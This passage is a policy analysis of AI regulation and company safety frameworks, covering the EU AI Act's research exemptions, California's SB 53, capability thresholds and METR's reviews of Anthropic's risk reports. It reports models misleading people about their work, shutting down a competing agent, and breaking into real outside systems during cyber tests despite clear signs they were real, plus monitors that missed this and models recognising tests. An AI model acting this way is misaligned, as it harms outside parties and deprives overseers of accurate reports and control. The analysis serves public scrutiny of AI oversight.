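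LawZero's candour about these gaps is evidence that its researchers are careful, and it makes the rest of their argument more credible, but it doesn't show that anything in the gaps is safe. Mentioning agents in the paper doesn't make an agent built on the predictor any less dangerous.

Readers can also lose sight of the limits. The same announcement that lists the exclusions says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of the risk that the predictor develops its own goals, but greater accuracy also makes the predictor more useful to someone planning to misuse it.

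The exclusions would be more useful as conditions for funding. The Canadian and German governments could require a new safety case before LawZero lets the predictor choose actions, trains it on the results of those actions, or releases its weights. LawZero has already identified most of the questions it would have to answer to make such a case.

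## The research exemption in the EU's AI Act

LawZero set the limits of its safety case itself, but the European Union has written a similar kind of limit into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, does not apply to AI made only for scientific research, so developers' duties can depend on what they made a system for. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed many duties but left the research exemptions and the definitions of purpose unchanged.

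The strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those intended for hiring, education, law enforcement and border control. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and then supplies it or puts it to use under their own name.

### Two exemptions for research

Article 2(6) exempts any AI system or model developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. A company building a commercial product can therefore rely on Article 2(8), but only until release or first use. Article 2(6) has no time limit, but the system must serve only science.

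The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover trials of high-risk systems in real conditions. To run one, a developer needs either a testing plan that meets the Act's conditions or a place in a "sandbox", a trial programme that regulators supervise.

Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, bases the exemptions on freedom of science and the wish not to undermine research. There is also a practical case for them, because a model that stays in a laboratory affects few outsiders, and most university groups could not afford the risk management, record-keeping and security measures required of a company selling a high-risk product. Legislators added the exemptions after critics objected to early drafts, which had none.

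The word "sole" makes Article 2(6) narrow. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that neither a model with a second purpose nor a general chatbot that a chemist uses for research qualifies. Because the Act does not define scientific research, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from work to develop a product or scale up its production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would count as scientific research, while finding ways to use processors more efficiently would count as product development.

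Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. CERN's particle collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and general knowledge from research can end up in the next product. It would be hard to say on which side of the line a Google paper about faster translation belonged in 2017.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3 defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as set out in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. This is a legal version of a project's stated scope. It is harder to abuse than a sentence in a grant application, because a provider can't easily call a system a research aid in the manual while advertising it to recruiters.

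The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The Act therefore covers more than stated aims, but mostly for high-risk systems. Because a system's intended purpose usually determines whether it is high-risk, a provider who intends a harmless use may never have to consider harmful ones.

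The Digital Omnibus departs from this approach in one area. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the supply of some systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, even if the provider never intended that use. The ban applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Legislators can therefore base a rule on what a system predictably does. This rule was easier to write because the harm was already widespread and easy to describe, which is rarely true of harms that might follow from early research.

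### From a university model to a hiring tool

Suppose a university trains a language model with 3 billion weights to study how people describe their work. It publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence. A company trains the model a little further, adds a web page where employers can upload applications, and sells the result as a tool for ranking candidates.

| Stage | University | Company | Employer |
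|---|---|---|---|
| Training and experiments | Exempt | Not involved | Not involved |
| Publishing the weights | Probably no duties, but this is disputed | Not involved | Not involved |
| Building the hiring tool | No duties | Exempt, except for trials on real applicants | Not involved |
| Selling and using the tool, once the high-risk rules apply | No duties | Full duties of a high-risk provider | Must follow the instructions and have a competent person oversee the tool |

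The company has to manage risks throughout the tool's life, check its data for bias, keep technical records, and make the tool accurate and secure. It must also carry out a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets these requirements. The company can do this itself, because among the listed high-risk uses only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor.

These duties start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than legislators first planned. If the company launches its tool before then, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the duties until it changes the design significantly. If the tool is for public authorities, providers and employers have until August 2030 to comply.

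The rules would differ if the university had published a complete system, such as a program for sorting job descriptions. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider, as does anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts their own name on it. The university would no longer be the provider of the company's version, but it would have to help the company comply by sharing documentation, disclosing known faults and giving access for testing. The Digital Omnibus spelled out this help and added fines for refusing it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that such rules can apply to developers who never worked on anything high-risk, and calls for clearer limits on their obligations.

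The university could avoid its duty to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, but this would not stop anyone from building the hiring tool.

The university owes the company even less because it published only weights. Suppliers of parts for a high-risk system must normally agree in writing on what information and help they will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source parts are exempt unless the part is a general-purpose model, which this one probably isn't. The company may therefore have to run its own tests to find out what the model learned.

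A change of purpose can also happen by accident. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applications with its Copilot assistant, but an employee at one company does it anyway. Under provisions that one lawyer called a potential "massive time bomb", that company might become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing.

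Before the university published the weights, the Act did not require anyone to ask whether the model would rank women lower than men, whether employers were likely to use it, or what else people could do with it. An ethics board or data-protection officer might have examined how the university collected its data, but that would not have answered these questions. The weights may have been online for years by the time the company tests its tool.

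For hiring, this division of labour is reasonable. The company knows how employers will use the tool, so it can test for unfair rankings much better than the university could. But this works only when the later user is a business that regulators can find. Someone who downloads the same weights to write fraudulent job offers won't carry out a conformity assessment, and the university had the last chance to consider that risk.

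### Whether publishing ends the exemption

In *Position: EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms of Major AI Conferences* (2026), Alina Wernick and Kristof Meding of the University of Tübingen object that the exemptions protect researchers too little. They point out that Article 2(6) covers putting a system into service but does not mention publishing it. Offering a model as a free download can count as placing it on the market if this happens "in the course of a commercial activity". Researchers who share models with their papers, as the main conferences encourage, might therefore lose the exemption.

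Other scholars think the Act largely exempts research. EU guidance on product law gives them some support, because it does not treat occasional supply by charities or hobbyists as commercial. Wernick and Meding reply that a narrow reading of "commercial" would let public bodies escape the Act. Their argument is not very convincing, since a public authority that uses AI for its own work puts it into service, and the definition of putting into service does not mention commerce. It is stronger when a university develops a model with a company, because it is hard to tell whether the release is the university's activity or the company's.

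Fines can reach €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules and €35 million for a prohibited practice. Wernick and Meding admit that regulators are unlikely to pursue research organisations first. They expect the damage to come from cautious university lawyers who advise against publishing at all.

One of their suggestions is to publish only a model's weights, because the high-risk duties apply to complete systems. This makes legal sense, but it gives researchers a bad incentive, because a university can switch off an online demonstration when somebody finds a problem but cannot recall weights. Licences create a similar problem. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model licensed only for research does not count as open source, so a university that tried to limit later use could face more paperwork than one that allowed any use.

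Wernick and Meding accept that researchers should sometimes withhold a system, but they consider rules for product manufacturers a poor way to decide when. They argue that if the EU wants to control dangerous publications, it should adopt safeguards designed for research. That seems right. A short review before release could assess what a model can do and how easily others could adapt it. It would cost far less than the high-risk procedure, and the university could still withhold the model.

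Interoperable Europe, an EU website, reports that stakeholders asked the Commission for more detail on the research exemptions as it prepared its guidance for 2026.

### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models depend much less on a model's purpose. A model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently do many different tasks, even if its developer made it for only one. Since generality is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 start with computing power. They treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, though a model above that threshold can fall outside the category and one below it can qualify.

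By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word or word piece in the training data. If the university trained its model on 500 billion words and word pieces, it used about 9 × 10²¹ operations, less than a tenth of the Commission's figure.

The threshold can cover a weaker model and exclude a stronger one. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so it would be above the threshold. The LLaMA model with 13 billion weights took about 7.8 × 10²² and would be below it, although it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, a fixed threshold will exclude more of the models it was meant to cover.

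The amount of computation used also determines when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original. The feedback training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3, so another company could have made the same change and stayed far below the threshold. Removing a model's safeguards can take even less computation.

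Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", such as a threat to public health or security across the EU. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. EUbusiness notes that the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026.

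For these largest models, assessment has to start long before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, which follows smaller experiments. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers the model's whole life. As Pistillo notes, signatories promise to continue development only if they find the systemic risks acceptable.

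This is a big improvement on waiting until the model is finished. But it leaves out the small experiments in which researchers discover new methods, and it doesn't cover a paper that describes a method, because a paper is neither a system nor a model. If the Act had existed in 2017, it would not have required Google to assess what others might do with the Transformer.

### Internal use and California's SB 53

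A developer can also use a powerful model for months without releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it to the public. Pistillo thinks the AI Act probably covers such internal use, because "putting into service" includes a provider's own use of a system in the EU. If the provider builds a general-purpose model into such a system, the model then counts as on the market.

Recital 97 makes this less certain. It excludes a developer's own model if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses one model to help design the next could argue that this is internal research, but a regulator could answer that the next model is the company's main product. Article 2(6) probably wouldn't help the company, since improving its own models is not purely scientific work.

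California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is clearer. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

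These duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer's purpose does not affect whether the duties apply, so a company could not avoid them by calling an internal model a research tool. The university and its hiring-tool customer are far too small for the law to cover. Even the large developers choose their own risk thresholds and assessment methods, although they must publish them.

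## How AI companies assess models before release

Leading developers commonly had safety frameworks before California's law required them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) notes that these voluntary policies were a foundation for that law and for the EU's AI Act. The policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company should add safeguards.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind begin their assessments with what a model can do, regardless of its intended use. A company may sell a model as a programming assistant, but its testers still check whether it could help someone make a nerve agent, because users may have purposes the company didn't intend. This approach accounts for later uses by anyone, provided that testers think of the right abilities and measure them well.

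### What the thresholds cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has four thresholds. A model reaches one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as science undergraduates, make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches a higher threshold if it could replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind.

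Models reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the pace brings two ninefold gains, which multiply to 81-fold.

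The last threshold concerns sabotage, and it depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely. A company could therefore cross the threshold by giving an old model more access. Anthropic expects this risk to appear first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how later models are trained and tested.

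OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, with two capability levels for each. "High" means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means it could open up new ones. For self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

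The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. It also includes a more tentative approach to models that might learn to undermine human control.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't all set thresholds for the same capabilities, so a model could cross a threshold in one company's policy but none in another's. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although its models have broken into real companies.

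### When the companies test

| Stage | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| During development | No fixed testing points in the policy | Safeguards required if a model reaches Critical | Repeated "early warning" tests |
| Before internal use | A review, which its August 2026 risk report describes | Covers internal agents that are a substantial advance | Safety case before large-scale use of models that reach the levels for AI research |
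| Public release | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Safeguards in place if the model reaches High | Safety case if the model reaches a critical level |
| What prompts a new assessment | Three to six months since the last report, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | An unexpected jump in ability, or new conditions such as releasing the weights | A test result above an alert level; more frequent tests if progress speeds up |

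Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis of a riskier internal model, but the 30 days start only when the company decides that the model is riskier. By then, its staff may have been using the model for some time.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts. OpenAI disclosed this even though it had a good commercial reason not to.

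It was less clear what should happen next. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) had pointed out that the framework gave no specific responses to a Critical result and few details of the tests. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the evidence about Astra had made its work on monitoring and containment during training more urgent. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public.

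### Gains after testing

A test measures what a model can do with the help the testers gave it at the time. Someone may later write better prompts, connect the model to a search engine, let it run and correct its own programs, or train it a little further.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated how much more training computation a developer would have needed to get the same improvement as each such addition provided. Most of the techniques they examined were worth more than a fivefold increase in computation, and some more than twentyfold, usually for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated that training a model to reason at length before it answers was worth about a tenfold increase on some benchmarks.

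Companies need a safety margin so that a model that passes today won't cross the danger threshold before the next test. Anthropic's first policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level.

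Suppose a model scores just below the alarm threshold. The company then increases effective compute nearly fourfold without having to test again, which uses up most of the margin. If someone also finds a technique equivalent to another fivefold increase, the total gain is about twentyfold, which puts the model's effective compute at more than three times the level the margin was supposed to protect.

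In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish a safety margin, because it could not confidently predict one. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the risk was minimal because models' abilities were improving fairly smoothly. That judgment was reasonable for the models of the time but gave little assurance about later ones.

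Google DeepMind tries to set its alert levels low enough to leave time before the next test, and to give models suitable tools during tests. A developer that has kept the weights private can also retest a model when a new technique appears, and add restrictions if necessary.

### Anthropic's models of July 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. The two most important were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, as low. ITmedia, a Japanese technology site, reported that the rating had been "very low" in February, and that Mythos 5 had misled people about the quality of its work and shut down a competing agent in tests.

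The argument has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm without anyone noticing. Several are about whether the models are inclined to do harm. Anthropic thinks the expected harm from bad behaviour it already knows about is low, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Others are about safeguards, and Anthropic is less confident in these. If a model did have such hidden misalignment, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The remaining claims are that the company has considered the right threats and that nobody has deliberately made a model misaligned.

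METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the training meant to make the models well behaved.

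The reviewers also found the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the methods used to reach the report's conclusion would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. They described their review as relatively lightweight, and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing.

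Agreement about the rating therefore hid a large disagreement about the reasons for it. METR's conclusion was much like the "inability argument" in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which holds only while a model remains too weak to do serious harm. A simple calculation shows how quickly it can fail:

chance of catastrophe = chance the model tries × chance it is able × chance the safeguards fail

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would be able to, and a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards would fail. Multiplied together, these give an overall chance of 1 in 40,000. If a later model has a 50 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and the other two chances stay the same, the overall chance rises to 1 in 80. The risk rises without any new mistake by the company, because it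 had been low only while the model was very unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe.

When ability is low, poor evidence about the other two factors also seems harmless. In the first case, if an assessor underestimated the chance of a bad motive by a factor of ten, the overall chance would still be 1 in 4,000. In the second, the same error would make it 1 in 8.

METR had relied on such an argument before, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which rested partly on the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had at least specified which future models its 2025 conclusion would apply to, a precaution that every finding of this kind needs.

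Anthropic's policy says that an early case against sabotage may "rely heavily on capability limitations", but that a later one will probably need evidence about a model's inclinations, limits on its access, and close monitoring. METR found the evidence weakest in those areas. Anthropic's risk report also warns that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

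The finding may have gone out of date sooner than such findings used to. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two. METR warned that this might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. If the pace has doubled, a risk report every six months covers as much progress as an annual report did before.

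### When a stated limit was false

An assessor can be wrong about the conditions of a test while it is running, as happened in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. An outside partner had built exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions told each model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

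- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then got into a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
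- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic wrote in July that the first three cases were closer to operational failures, because the models had said they thought they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew part of that explanation, because Mythos 5 had ignored strong signs that the systems were real. When Anthropic replayed parts of the episode and made those signs clearer, the model acknowledged that it might do real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise, but it judged the behaviour reckless.

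So the false limit was only part of the problem. Anthropic believes that a properly isolated test would have prevented the incidents, which is probably right, but it would also have left the recklessness undiscovered. The company's earlier tests had not shown how severe it was.

The fourth case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't notice it until August. So when the company published its February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6, it didn't know that an early version of the model had broken into other people's systems the month before. Anthropic missed the case in its first search of about 141,000 test records. It later scanned roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

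Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the model has acted, and found that this monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that nothing was real. Other new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The drop is encouraging, but these models did harm only after saying that the exercise was simulated, and this time they were right. The result is therefore weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

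CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed an incident similar to Anthropic's, and Google later confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions online.

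All of this harm came from models being tested with some safeguards switched off so that testers could see what the models could do. Testing before release reduces the risk to the public, but a capable model can do damage during the test.

### Stronger models inside the companies

Release is also becoming a poor guide to when a model starts to have effects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In between, it gave selected partners access so they could strengthen their defences. The delay probably made the release safer, but for about four months Anthropic had abilities that most outsiders could not examine.

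In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

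OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic is right about internal use, because a model that never reaches the public can still help to design its successor, write the code that trains it and run the tests meant to check it. Internal use keeps the model from outside attackers as long as nobody steals the weights, but it gives the model access to the systems where sabotage would do the most damage.

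METR has tried assessing companies instead of individual releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a June 2026 progress report, METR argued that, for risks from misalignment, repeating such assessments periodically was much more promising than testing one model at its public release. Periodic assessments would also catch an old model that had been given new powers.

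In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for a law that would make a leading developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His plan also includes compulsory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would bend regulation to suit the leading companies.

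The proposed wait is about as long as one serious investigation. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks. An investigation that long would leave almost no time to fix any problems it found, so the power to extend the wait matters as much as the wait itself. Somebody would also have to decide when a model counted as "much stronger". If the developer decided, it could start using the model first and begin the wait later. California's requirement to report on internal risks, normally every three months, would not prevent this.

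### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to proceed. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards. Both companies set their own thresholds, run many of the tests and interpret the results, even though finding that a model is dangerous would cost them money.

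METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the company had adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

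Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) as saying that, on her reading, Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's central estimate was that progress had roughly doubled, and that AI's help probably explained most of the increase. But its range was about 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be well below the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

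The answer affects how much outside scrutiny Anthropic has to accept. Its policy guarantees a full external review only if a report covers a model that the company concludes has crossed this threshold and the public version omits important information. Senior people at Anthropic, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, judge whether the omissions are that important. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, but otherwise Anthropic doesn't have to commission one if it doubts that a model has crossed the threshold.

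METR, an outside reviewer, is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but they decide whether to give it access to their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's study of Anthropic's research. McCandlish said this evidence could have helped competitors speed up their own work. He may well be right, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of data they can't see. Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff access much like that of its own employees.

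Cotra complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make standard claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, so auditors have little to audit. LawZero's safety case for its predictor is more exact about its assumptions, but nobody has yet built the full system it describes.

A company can also change its own thresholds when they become inconvenient. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. In the original version, it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In the February 2026 rewrite, it dropped the promise to act regardless of what competitors did. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that this broke promises on which people had based important decisions.

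Anthropic answers that total risk depends on every leading developer. If the careful ones stopped, it argues, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do useful safety research. Amodei has also defended the changes as necessary flexibility. This defense has some merit, since a rule fixed in 2023 would have been poorly suited to the models of 2026. But Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model, if necessary to contain the risk, applies when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It promises much less when competitors are close behind, which is when it would be most tempted to cut corners. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

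Anthropic puts some limits on the argument that others would cause the same harm. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision.

The best defence of company thresholds is that outsiders can hold a company to them. Cotra could argue that Anthropic had crossed a threshold because Anthropic had published a numerical definition of it. Developers also know their models better than anyone else, and OpenAI's warning about Astra shows that they sometimes report unwelcome results. But much depends on the people applying the rules. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's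 *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), he said that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that new rules would not fix this without a change of culture.

Anthropic writes in its own policy that it would probably be best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. The United States has taken a small step in that direction. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later.
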